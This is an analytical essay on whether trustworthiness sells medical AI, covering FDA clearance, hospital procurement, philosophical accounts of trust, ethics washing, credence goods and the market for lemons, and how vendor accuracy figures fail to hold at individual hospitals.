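# Trustworthiness as a commercial asset in medical AI: how trust and reputation shape sales, contracts and patient welfare

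## Who buys medical AI, and the claim that trust sells it

Medical AI is software that uses machine learning to do part of the work of health care. It marks suspicious spots on X-rays, estimates which patients are about to get worse, writes up consultations, checks insurance claims and answers health questions from the public. The vendor is the company that develops or sells the software. The buyer is whoever pays the vendor, usually a hospital, medical practice or insurer, and patients seldom choose the software they depend on.

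A hopeful view of this market is that patients still do well, because good products sell. In *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) reason that if a product performs well and the people around it trust it, more products of the same type will follow, sales will rise or buyers will renew their contracts, and product development will benefit. They add that trust among patients and clinicians improves the company's reputation, which brings "more business opportunities and potentially lucrative collaborations", while untrustworthy applications and their creators "will lose business, funding, and reputation".

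A table in the same article lists three things a company can do that benefit both industry and patients. The first is to build explainable systems, since physicians will use a system they trust over one they do not. The second is to protect its reputation, because a bad one can hamper a product, while a good one may raise sales and so fund further development. The table adds that a good reputation "proves to the public that a company has the right intentions", which overstates what a reputation can show. The third is to offer "overall healthcare benefits" through tools such as scheduling software, which has less to do with trust than the other two. Khan and colleagues recommend such tools partly because they let companies avoid the legal and ethical complications of technology that touches patients. This recommendation avoids the conflict between profit and patients, but it is not evidence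 that trust is profitable.

Khan and colleagues assert that trust sells medical AI but do not test the claim. They give no sales figures or renewal rates, and the only work they cite in the passage is a 2022 National Academy of Medicine paper on barriers to adopting diagnostic AI. They also warn that working for patients is at "direct odds" with maximizing short-term profit. They point to the arthritis drug Vioxx, whose manufacturer suppressed knowledge of its harms, and worry that companies could likewise steer algorithms towards unnecessary tests or expensive medication. In the long run, they expect clinicians to use a product of proven value more, which will earn the vendor more. Much then depends on how long the vendor can afford to wait for that revenue.

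### Five kinds of product

Image-reading devices are the most familiar kind of medical AI. DeepHealth's Chest XRay, for example, finds and marks suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs. It gained US clearance in September, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

Risk predictors work inside the electronic health record, the hospital's database of patient notes and results. Epic, a leading seller of record systems, supplies one that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that this tool is in more than half of US hospitals.

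An ambient scribe, such as the one made by Abridge, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Insurers use claim-review tools to help decide which care to pay for and for how long. One such tool, nH Predict from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Members of the public ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT about their symptoms and test results.

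| Product | Who pays | Who uses it | Who bears the harm if it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-reading device | Hospital or imaging practice | Radiologist | Patient with a missed disease or a needless biopsy |
| Risk predictor | Hospital, often through its record-system contract | Nurses and doctors | Patient whose decline goes unnoticed; staff who chase false alarms |
| Ambient scribe | Hospital or practice | Clinician | Patient with a wrong record; clinician who signed it |
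| Claim-review tool | Insurer | Insurer's reviewers | Patient who goes without care or pays for it; unpaid hospital |
| Public chatbot | User, by subscription, or an advertiser | The same user | The user |

The person who pays can be the person who gets hurt only in the last row, and only if the user has a subscription. Hospitals carry some of the risk. For *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2023), Kim, Boag and colleagues interviewed 89 people, most of them at US health organizations, and found that those organizations felt the burden of legal liability whether they built their AI or bought it. But many errors are too small or too odd to lead to a lawsuit. At Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, a summarization tool processed a nurse's note about housekeeping turning over a room and produced a summary saying the care team had "cleaned the patient", according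 to Intermountain's chief executive in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026).

### What clearance means

Software that counts as a medical device needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a vendor may sell it in the United States, unless an exemption applies. Most AI devices get that permission through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The vendor picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and submits data to show that its own product is "substantially equivalent". According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technology, it meets the test. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the device is as safe and effective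 as the predicate. The data can come from patients, bench tests or software validation. If the FDA agrees that the devices are equivalent, it sends a letter that "clears" the new one for sale, usually without first inspecting the vendor's facilities.

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations of AI devices up to June 2026, some for successive versions of the same product. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k) and 40 through De Novo, a route for low- to moderate-risk devices with no predicate. The remaining 21 came through premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness for high-risk devices.

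The routes also differ in speed. Among AI devices authorized by 2024, the median review took 134 days for 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. A De Novo grant can open the faster 510(k) route to other vendors. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants created product categories that later had 181 clearances through 510(k).

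Clearance means that a device resembles one already on the market. Hardly any vendors have tested whether patients do better with their device (Abulibdeh and colleagues found such a test for three of 1,357 devices). The FDA doesn't treat a past clearance as strong evidence of a company's competence. In April 2026 it refused a petition by Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) on certain conditions. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, according to the agency, holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" even in the processes behind the cleared device. The FDA had reviewed several years of cleared devices in one category of this software. It had put every application on hold at some point, each time partly because of performance testing or results, and many of the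 applications came from companies with an earlier authorization.

Several of the products in the table never go through this process. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Software that analyses medical images still counts as a device (*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Cooley). To be excluded from the definition, software must, among other things, let a professional check the basis of its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on it.

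The FDA loosened its interpretation of these rules in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it now intends to tolerate software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is "clinically appropriate", but it does not define that phrase. The CITI Program, a training provider, says decision support aimed at patients is still "generally device territory". It is less clear how far that applies to general-purpose chatbots. Scribes and claim-review tools mostly count as clerical or administrative software, so their buyers have no FDA decision to rely on.

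### From pilot to renewal

The people whom Kim and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and early 2023 described a purchase in eight stages. A hospital picks a problem, sets requirements for the software, decides how to measure success, redesigns the workflow, tests the product locally, rolls it out, monitors it, and eventually updates or retires it. The local test may be a "silent trial", in which the software runs on live data while clinicians work without its output. But interviewees also said that some clinical leaders with a connection to a vendor could start a purchase without any central evaluation. When hospitals asked for evidence about a product, vendors often did not have it or would not share it.

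*Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) describes how McLeod Health, a nonprofit system with seven hospitals in the Carolinas, bought an AI scribe. McLeod began its search in early 2024 and shortlisted four vendors from two industry listings, excluding any that raised doubts about data security, finances or capacity to grow. Staff then played patients in 15 scripted visits, with difficult accents and interruptions, and 25 evaluators ranked the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them. Vendor 1 came first with 57 points, followed by vendor 2 with 44 and vendor 3 with 25. The fourth vendor dropped out over price and contract terms.

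The top two vendors then demonstrated their products inside Epic's record system, and their ranking reversed. Of the nearly 20 physicians who saw both demonstrations, 90% preferred vendor 2. The technical reviewers agreed, citing vendor 2's voice commands, chart summaries and help with billing and coding. McLeod cancelled a planned side-by-side trial and gave vendor 2 a 90-day pilot without usage fees.

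McLeod's leaders judged the pilot by weighing costs against what clinicians reported about the scribe and their workload, without setting a numerical target for success. Among the 23 clinicians whose data they analysed, time spent on notes fell by 28% and projected revenue rose. These were the heavier users, because the analysis excluded 16 others who had used the scribe too little. McLeod then negotiated a new usage-based price with a monthly cap, and offered the scribe to any interested clinician who did not already have a human scribe.

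Frost presents the process as a defence against buying on reputation. A lesser-known vendor did beat a prominent one, but the vendor with the better notes lost. The winning vendor has since invited Frost onto its advisory board. Other health systems run longer pilots. UCHealth in Colorado tried Abridge's scribe with 250 providers for nine months before extending it to nearly a third of its roughly 6,000 clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UCHealth selects systemwide AI scribe*.

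A vendor's record should count most when a contract comes up for renewal, because the buyer has used the product by then. Sometimes the buyer's trust depends on one part of that record, such as how the vendor uses patient data, rather than on the product's accuracy. The American Hospital Association reports that CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, dropped its scribe vendor during a renegotiation because the vendor could not meet the health system's requirements on the use of patient data.

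Other renewals depend on money or convenience. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) describes executives asking whether an application returns enough to justify keeping it, and whether they still need a separate vendor now that Epic offers its own AI. Epic announced a built-in scribe in February 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *Epic shakes up the AI ambient listening market with integrated option* (2026) says it could displace Abridge, Suki and other independent products. Those vendors could lose contracts even if their scribes work well.

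### The claim as an argument

Spelled out, the view that trust sells medical AI, and that patients gain as a result, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Buyers can tell whether a product works.
2. They reward and punish vendors accordingly.
3. This makes reliability more profitable than the appearance of reliability.
4. What buyers reward is good for patients.

Therefore, profit gives vendors a reason to serve patients.

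Khan and colleagues state the second premise and come close to stating the fourth when they write that higher sales benefit both the corporation and patients. They leave the first and third unstated. The argument needs all four. If one of the first three is false, a vendor may gain little by being reliable. If only the fourth is false, the vendor still has reason to be reliable, but in ways that serve someone other than the patient. The conclusion concerns only incentives, so even if the argument failed, a vendor might still serve patients out of conscience or fear of the law.

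The first premise would be false if buyers could not see a product's mistakes in ordinary use. Carey reports that the FDA, in its answer to Harrison.ai, gave the example of breast screening, where a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The premise would also be false if vendors withheld the evidence, or if pilots measured time saved but not accuracy. But buyers need not find everything out themselves. A hospital knows enough for the argument to hold if it can rely on careful tests by another hospital or a ratings firm.

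Buyers might also know how good a product is and not act on that knowledge. Replacing software the whole staff has learned is expensive, and buyers may choose a mediocre tool that comes with their patient record system over a better one that needs its own contract. The second premise would be false if renewals followed price and convenience, and products with poor track records kept their customers about as often as products with good ones.

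The third premise depends on which of two kinds of spending is more profitable. A vendor can pay to make its product more accurate, or it can pay for a smoother demonstration and some happy testimonials. If both bring in the same sales and the second costs less, a profit-seeking vendor will choose the second, even in a market whose buyers punish every failure they notice. Delay can have the same effect, because a vendor pays for reliability now and recovers the money over years through its reputation. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe start-ups on short funding cycles whose investors give far more weight to FDA clearance than to evidence of clinical benefit. If the owners of such a company can sell it before its product's failures damage its reputation, the premise is false for them.

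The fourth premise would be false if buyers were content with products that leave patients worse off. Patient welfare includes the cost and burden of care as well as health, so an AI scribe might leave patients worse off without making anyone ill if it led to larger bills for the same visits. How often buyers' and patients' interests conflict probably depends on the product. A radiology practice and its patients both want the tumour found, but an insurer and its member may want different things from a claim review, especially when the care is expensive and the case for it is borderline.

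## Trustworthiness, trust and reputation are different things

Trustworthiness, trust and reputation often occur without one another, but Khan and colleagues move freely between trustworthy products, trusted products and companies with a good reputation, as if each brought the others with it. A product or company is trustworthy if it reliably does what the people who depend on it need it to do. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a product or company, whether or not it deserves that trust. Reputation is what a market believes about a seller, based on the seller's past conduct and on what others say. A start-up may have a reliable product and no reputation. A nurse may distrust a tool from an admired company because she has watched it miss patients.

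### What trusting someone involves

We often rely on things and people without trusting them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that to trust people is to rely on their good will towards us, and not just on their habits or fears. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, told the time by his regular habits. If he had overslept, they might have been late, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had relied only on his routine. Baier's initial definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

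In one of Baier's examples, which resembles the market for medical AI, someone has poisoned food in the local shops. Customers may still rely on the shopkeeper to guard his shelves because he cares about his profits. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as that wish does not conflict with profit. A hospital that counts on a vendor because trust sells medical AI is depending on the vendor's concern for profit. In Baier's terms, it is relying on the vendor without necessarily trusting it.

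Baier also saw that trust has limits. One person trusts another with a particular thing and leaves them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. Hospitals set such limits too. CommonSpirit Health dropped its scribe vendor over the use of patient data, a separate issue from how well the software writes notes.

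Russell Hardin's account of trust fits business dealings more easily. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Hardin (2002) wrote that one person trusts another because she thinks he wants their relationship to continue, and so has his own reason to take her interests seriously. He called this "encapsulated interest". A hospital can trust a vendor in this sense if the vendor wants the contract renewed. Patients usually have no contract to renew, so this motive protects them only as far as the hospital insists on their protection.

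The quality of such a judgement depends on the information behind it. Hardin argued in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* that people have to use whatever knowledge they have to decide whom to trust, and that bad experiences can make them less trusting. Two hospitals with different knowledge or experience may therefore both have good reason to view the same product differently.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks much public discussion is mistaken in treating a lack of trust as the problem to solve. O'Neill (2013) writes in *How to trust intelligently* that trust is well placed if the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter concerned. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life". Her example is the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, when they needed to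 trust less, or at least to trust someone else.

In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill points out that misplaced trust can be "quite valuable to those in the business of duping others". She also warns against treating other people's trust as evidence, as advertisers do when they suggest that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

A seller's reputation comes partly from its conduct, which is good evidence of trustworthiness, and partly from buyers copying one another, which is poor evidence. The wide use of Epic's sepsis tool shows that hospitals have accepted it, but is weak evidence of how well it finds sepsis. Patients are even further removed from the evidence. Herzog, Blank and Stahl (2024), in *Towards trustworthy medical AI ecosystems*, describe how trust can pass along a chain, so that a patient trusts a product because someone she trusts has found it trustworthy.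 If the hospital has misjudged the product, the patient makes the same mistake and probably has no way of noticing it.

### Whether anyone can trust software

It is odd to speak of trusting a computer program by Baier's and Hardin's standards. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that we can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it as we trust a doctor. In his example, a burglar who has seen a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month relies on her to do so again. A patient with a painful chronic illness relies on the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, but he also trusts the doctor, whereas the burglar does not trust the homeowner.

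Hatherley gives two main reasons why patients cannot trust software as they trust a doctor. Software has no motives, so it cannot act out of good will or concern for the patient's interests. It also cannot bear an obligation. People who trust a doctor think she ought to do what they have trusted her to do, and may blame her if she fails. If an AI's wrong diagnosis leads to an avoidable death, blaming the AI makes no sense, and people look instead to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley worries about a future in which AI is so accurate that doctors have to defer to it. Patients would then depend on something they cannot trust, and would lose part of what makes the relationship with a doctor valuable. He prefers the term "reliable AI" and would keep the word "trust" for relations between agents.

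Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that we need not assume trust is always between humans. On their account, a physician trusts an AI when she relies on it with little monitoring or control of whatever makes it trustworthy. This does not require the software to have any uniquely human property. At first she merely relies on the AI, while looking at its outputs for different sorts of patient, such as the young or those with several illnesses, and talking to its developers and to colleagues who understand AI. She gradually learns how well it performs and where it tends to go wrong, and she begins to trust it when she can largely stop checking.

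If Ferrario and colleagues are right, trust is part of what makes a product worth buying. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes the whole report for any chest X-ray it classes as normal, so no radiologist has to follow up. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal scans and recognised 36.4% of the normal ones as normal. A hospital saves radiologists' time only on the scans that nobody checks, so mistakes on those scans are likely to go unnoticed.

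In *Medical AI*, Mainz objects to Hatherley that even if AI cannot be trustworthy, this matters little, because we mostly care whether it is reliable. That seems right for a patient whose X-ray no human will see. Hatherley deliberately leaves trust in institutions aside, but his point about motives still applies to the company behind the software, which, unlike its product, has interests and makes promises.

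Another way to separate trust from reliance is by whether someone has made a promise or other commitment, a distinction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* takes from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A man who counts on his friend to bring lunch is merely relying on her if she never committed to it, but he can reasonably feel betrayed if she led him to expect lunch and doesn't bring it. A vendor that tells a hospital it will monitor its model or keep recordings private has made such a commitment. Goisauf (2025), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, similarly holds that trust in medical AI concerns the intentions and actions of the people who design and manage it, as well as the system's performance.

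A hospital has to judge both the product and the company, and it may reach different verdicts on them. For example, an honest vendor may sell a weak algorithm, or a company with an accurate algorithm may collect more patient data than it admits.

### Trustworthy or not, trusted or not

*Finding Consensus*, by Starke, Gille and colleagues, draws on a panel of 18 experts in fields including medicine, computer science and philosophy. It defines trusting a medical AI as giving it discretion over a specific health care task, which is close to the definition used by Ferrario and colleagues. The experts also agreed that we should promote only "warranted" trust, meaning trust that is justified and well grounded. People can trust a product that does not deserve it, or fail to trust one that does.

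In *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, Starke and Ienca (2022) classify the possible cases of trust and distrust. The table below adapts their scheme to the buyer's decision and adds what each outcome means for the vendor and the patient.

| | The buyer trusts it | The buyer does not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The product is trustworthy | A hospital lets a well-tested X-ray tool report normal scans alone. The vendor earns money and the patient benefits. | A clinic drops a well-tested tool after one strange recommendation. The vendor has paid for reliability and loses the sale; the patient loses a useful tool. |
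| The product is not trustworthy | Aggressive marketing persuades a clinic to use a cancer adviser that recommends dangerous treatment. The vendor earns money, at least for a while, and the patient suffers. | A clinic turns down a diagnostic tool because its training data came only from populations unlike the clinic's patients. The vendor earns nothing and the patient avoids bad advice. |

Vendors make money in both left-hand cells, where buyers trust the product, but patients benefit only in the top left, where the product also works. If buyers trusted all the good products and none of the bad ones, the top right and bottom left would be empty, and vendors would have to be trustworthy to sell anything. The bottom left can be the most profitable cell for a time, because the vendor has saved the cost of making the product reliable. The top right is the worst cell for a vendor, which has paid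 to make the product reliable but has no customers.

Starke and Ienca's example of an untrustworthy system is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested overly aggressive treatments for cancer patients. They note that such a system may still give good advice to a particular patient. A doctor who trusts it from then on because it agreed with the guidelines once is relying on too little evidence, as is one who rejects a generally good system because of a single bad answer. Both mistakes are easy to make during a short pilot, when the buyer has seen few cases.

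Starke and Ienca also split each cell by the user's reasons. Someone may trust a good system for a bad reason, such as convenience. The patient does well this time, but the same user is likely to trust a bad system that is just as convenient. Bad reasons can also mislead vendors. When a hospital buys an accurate product because it is convenient, the sale rewards convenience and gives the vendor no reason to conclude that accuracy helped sell the product.

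The table simplifies by treating "trustworthy" as a single fact about a product. A tool can be reliable for one population and poor for another, or do exactly what an insurer needs while failing the insurer's members.

### When trust and accuracy part ways

Experiments suggest that greater accuracy does not necessarily make people trust medical AI more. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, a study of hospital pharmacy services that prepare intravenous drugs, summarizes several earlier results. In one set of experiments, participants preferred a human physician to an AI that performed as well or better, because they thought the AI would ignore what was unique about them. Other work found that people disliked having an AI make medical decisions whatever the outcome, and that they did not trust an algorithm more even when they knew it was superior.

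These results belong in the top right of the table. However, they concern people's attitudes, and patients seldom choose the software. Patients' reluctance reduces a vendor's sales only if hospitals or doctors share it or yield to it. The results still show that a vendor can improve its product, and even prove the improvement, without winning more trust.

Factors other than performance can also affect trust. Starke and Ienca cite simulations by Alam and Mueller in which patients' trust and satisfaction depended on the context and presentation of an AI's explanations. Starke and Ienca conclude that it is "far from clear" that the most trustworthy model wins the most trust, and warn that explanations can serve as cover for a poorly trained model. This weakens Khan and colleagues' case for explainable systems, because a good explanation helps a doctor catch errors but a merely persuasive one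 makes her less likely to look for them. Vendors may also find that merely persuasive explanations sell as well as good ones.

Too much trust and too little both do harm. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* describes how people typically avoid systems they distrust and misuse systems they trust too much. Bürger, Amann and colleagues (2024), in *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare*, argue that misplaced trust is the main danger, more serious than too little trust. They note that developers often test health care models under unrealistic conditions, and the models do considerably worse on new data. Journals may also be more likely to publish successes. Even a doctor who has read the published studies carefully could therefore trust a tool more than it deserves.

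Buyers can act only on what they believe about a product, so reliability increases sales only to the extent that buyers see it. A vendor can spend money on improving the product or on improving buyers' impression of it. Some spending, such as funding an honest published trial, does both, but a vendor looking for the cheapest way to win trust has no special reason to choose it.

### Ethics washing

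Companies can try to appear trustworthy without being so through ethics washing, which Bürger and colleagues describe as displaying ethical values to calm the public while the criticised conduct continues inside the organization. They think the phrase "trustworthy AI" invites this practice because nobody has said how to measure trustworthiness. They cite a review in which 75% of major ethics guidelines offered only high-level principles with very little detail. Many guidelines call for fairness, for example, but there are more than 20 measures of fairness, and some conflict. A company could pick the measure on which its product looks best and truthfully report that it had tested for fairness.

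The critics also blame the people who wrote the guidelines. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of four ethicists in the group of 52 that drafted the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI, and he called the result "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague". Bürger and colleagues take his account to mean that the group may have kept the concept vague to suit industry. That is one insider's view of the motives. The vagueness is easier to establish, and it lets companies claim the label with little effort, whatever the drafters intended. Bürger and colleagues still see a use for the guidelines, and they describe rigorous methods for applying them, such as Z-Inspection, in which experts from several disciplines assess a particular system. But they fear that less careful companies will claim the same success without doing the work.

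Herzog and colleagues find a milder form of the problem in official policy. The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI proposed an "ecosystem of trust" to "speed up the uptake of the technology". Herzog and colleagues object that politicians often treat trust and acceptance as goals in themselves, without asking whether either would be warranted. A government that measures success by adoption will count a sale in the bottom left of the table as progress.

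A false appearance may be hard to keep up for long. Khan and colleagues assume something like this when they expect untrustworthy companies to lose business and reputation. O'Neill offers some support, since she observes that the untrustworthy have to hide what they are, and that their claims fail if others can readily detect the deception. Users also learn about the tools they use. Ferrario and colleagues describe a physician who studies a tool's errors before she trusts it, and she would be difficult to mislead with marketing.

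The reply depends on how well users can spot mistakes. A doctor who reads a scribe's draft straight after the visit can often tell that it is wrong, because she was in the room. The FDA gives breast screening as an example of where doctors cannot easily see errors, and a poor product there could keep its good reputation for much longer. Exposure may also harm honest vendors. O'Neill complains that commentators take a scandal such as the one over Enron's auditors and suggest that the whole profession is just as bad. If hospitals reason this way about medical AI, one vendor's failure will cost its competitors sales.

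## Why buyers struggle to see whether a product works

Whether buyers can tell if a product works depends on which of its qualities they are judging. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a customer can check before buying, from experience qualities, which the customer discovers only later. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge with confidence even after using it. In an example from *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, a patient whose surgeon has removed a healthy appendix feels just as well afterwards as if the operation had been necessary. Bad outcomes can mislead too, since a wisdom tooth that was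 perfect at the last check-up may still start to hurt.

Most medical AI products have qualities of all three kinds.

| Product | What the buyer can check before purchase | What the buyer learns in use | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-reading device | Price; fit with the imaging system | Speed; obvious false marks | Disease that both the device and the radiologist missed |
| Risk predictor | Price; whether it runs inside the record system | How often it sounds an alarm | Whether a patient who recovered after an alarm was ever in danger |
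| Ambient scribe | Price; style of the notes in a demonstration | Time saved; errors the clinician notices | Omissions the clinician has also forgotten |
| Claim-review tool | Price; speed | Effect on what the insurer pays out | Whether patients who were refused care needed it |
| Public chatbot | Price; often a free trial | Clarity and convenience | Whether the advice was right |

An AI scribe is mostly an experience good, since clinicians can often spot its mistakes as they use it. A risk predictor is closer to a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. Suppose an alarm sounds, a nurse calls the doctor, and the patient recovers after treatment. The hospital can't tell from this case alone whether the alarm saved him or he would have recovered anyway.

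Buyers of medical care of any kind struggle to judge whether it works. Kenneth Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, argued that recovery from disease is as unpredictable as falling ill, and that doctors know far more than patients about what a treatment can do. Patients also cannot try an operation before having it. Arrow thought that society partly makes up for this through licensing and the expectation that doctors will put the patient's welfare ahead of their own profit. A software vendor has no such professional duty to the patient, so a hospital has more reason to check the vendor's claims.

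Hospitals have an advantage over Darby and Karni's customers because they see thousands of patients and keep records. A pathologist who examines a thousand removed appendices can tell how often the surgeon was right to operate, even though a patient cannot tell whether he needed the operation. Similarly, a hospital can compare a tool's alarms with what later happened to its patients. This is best done during a silent trial, before staff see the alarms. Once staff act on the alarms, they prevent some of the emergencies the tool predicted, which makes those correct alarms look false.

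### A market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows what can happen to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its main example is used cars, but the reasoning also applies to hospital software.

Suppose half the AI products on offer are worth $1.0 million to a hospital and half are worth $0.2 million. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $0.6 million. If a good product costs $0.7 million to supply, its vendor would lose at least $0.1 million on each sale, so it leaves the market. Hospitals realise that only poor products remain, and the price falls to $0.2 million. Vendors of poor products can stay in business if their costs are lower than that. Good products are no longer sold, even though hospitals would have paid more than the $0.7 million they cost to supply.

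Good vendors could stay in the market if at least five-eighths of the products were good, because the average product would then be worth $0.7 million or more. Even rough testing can keep good products on the market, provided enough hospitals do it. Suppose half the products are good, and a hospital's trial passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. Four out of five products that pass are then good, and a product that passes is worth $0.84 million on average, which is enough for a good vendor to sell at a profit.

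*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI in general is already a market for lemons, where a company that pays for safety teams and careful testing cannot charge more for its product because outsiders cannot see the difference. Investors have the same trouble. In a survey the paper cites of 56 people working in venture capital, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. Publishing a product's weaknesses can also hurt an honest vendor, since plaintiffs and competitors may use the information.

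The market for medical AI has not shrunk, even though buyers struggle to see whether products work. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The share with generative AI built into their record systems rose from 32% to 61% in a year.

This growth could mean that hospitals can tell good products from bad ones, or that they are buying for qualities they can easily see, such as time saved. They may also be too optimistic. Akerlof's buyers know how common lemons are, but a hospital that wrongly believes nine in ten products are good would pay up to $0.92 million in the example above. Vendors of good products could then stay in the market, but vendors of poor ones would get the same price and make more money because their costs are lower. We can't tell from sales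 figures which explanation is right.

### Why a vendor's figures may not hold locally

Vendors often describe accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. A nurse who hears an alarm needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the chance that this patient has the condition. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition.

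Take a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals that each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

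A vendor could honestly test a tool at a teaching hospital full of very sick patients and report that nearly half its alarms were right. At a hospital where fewer patients are that sick, the tool would have the same sensitivity and specificity, but staff would respond to about six false alarms for every true one and might learn to ignore them all.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change from one group of patients to another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, with more than 2.3 million patients. One tool identifies patients who may be nearing the end of life. At the same alarm threshold, it caught 23% of the relevant patients in a study of people aged 65 or older in the southeastern United States, and 63% in a study of Stanford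 patients with metastatic cancer. Its specificity was 98% in the first group and 70% in the second.

Patel and colleagues mainly compared the tools by AUROC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a patient who goes on to have the predicted outcome than to one who does not. AUROC is 1 for a perfect tool and 0.5 for random guessing.

Epic's own scores for the end-of-life tool averaged 0.89, but the outside studies averaged 0.76. For a tool that predicts missed appointments, Epic reported 0.77 and the outside studies found 0.62. Epic's sepsis and readmission tools also did worse than the company had reported. Its deterioration index, which warns that a patient is getting sicker, did about as well as advertised, scoring 0.79 in the outside studies against Epic's 0.80.

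Even an accurate average may be a poor guide to how well a product works at a particular hospital. In one study of seven hospitals, the deterioration index scored from 0.72 to 0.85. The readmission tool scored 0.76 at Duke Raleigh Hospital but 0.51, close to chance, among Duke outpatients receiving antibiotic therapy. Patel and colleagues warn against generalising from such an unusually narrow group, but the result would matter to a clinic that treats these patients. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and other hospitals have different patients, so these differences don't mean that Epic misreported its results.

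A product that tests well at a hospital can also perform worse there later, as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. For example, a model may have learned that doctors order a certain blood test when they are worried about a patient. If the hospital starts ordering that test for everyone, an order no longer indicates that a doctor is worried. The vendor may also change the model in a software update. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) recommends that hospitals get advance notice of such changes and validate the product again after updates. Testing is therefore a cost for as long as the hospital uses the product.

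### How many hospitals test

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Paige Nong and colleagues found that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy using data from their own hospital or health system, and 44% had done so for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. A test for bias checks whether a model makes more mistakes for some groups of patients, such as those of a particular race.

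*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports some improvement on those 2023 figures. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 71% had tested all or most of them, up from 63%. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology. The share that had tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

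Fewer hospitals test thoroughly. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same 2024 survey and found that about 47% of hospitals using predictive models checked most or all of them for accuracy, for bias and again after launch. Another 33% did none of these three checks.

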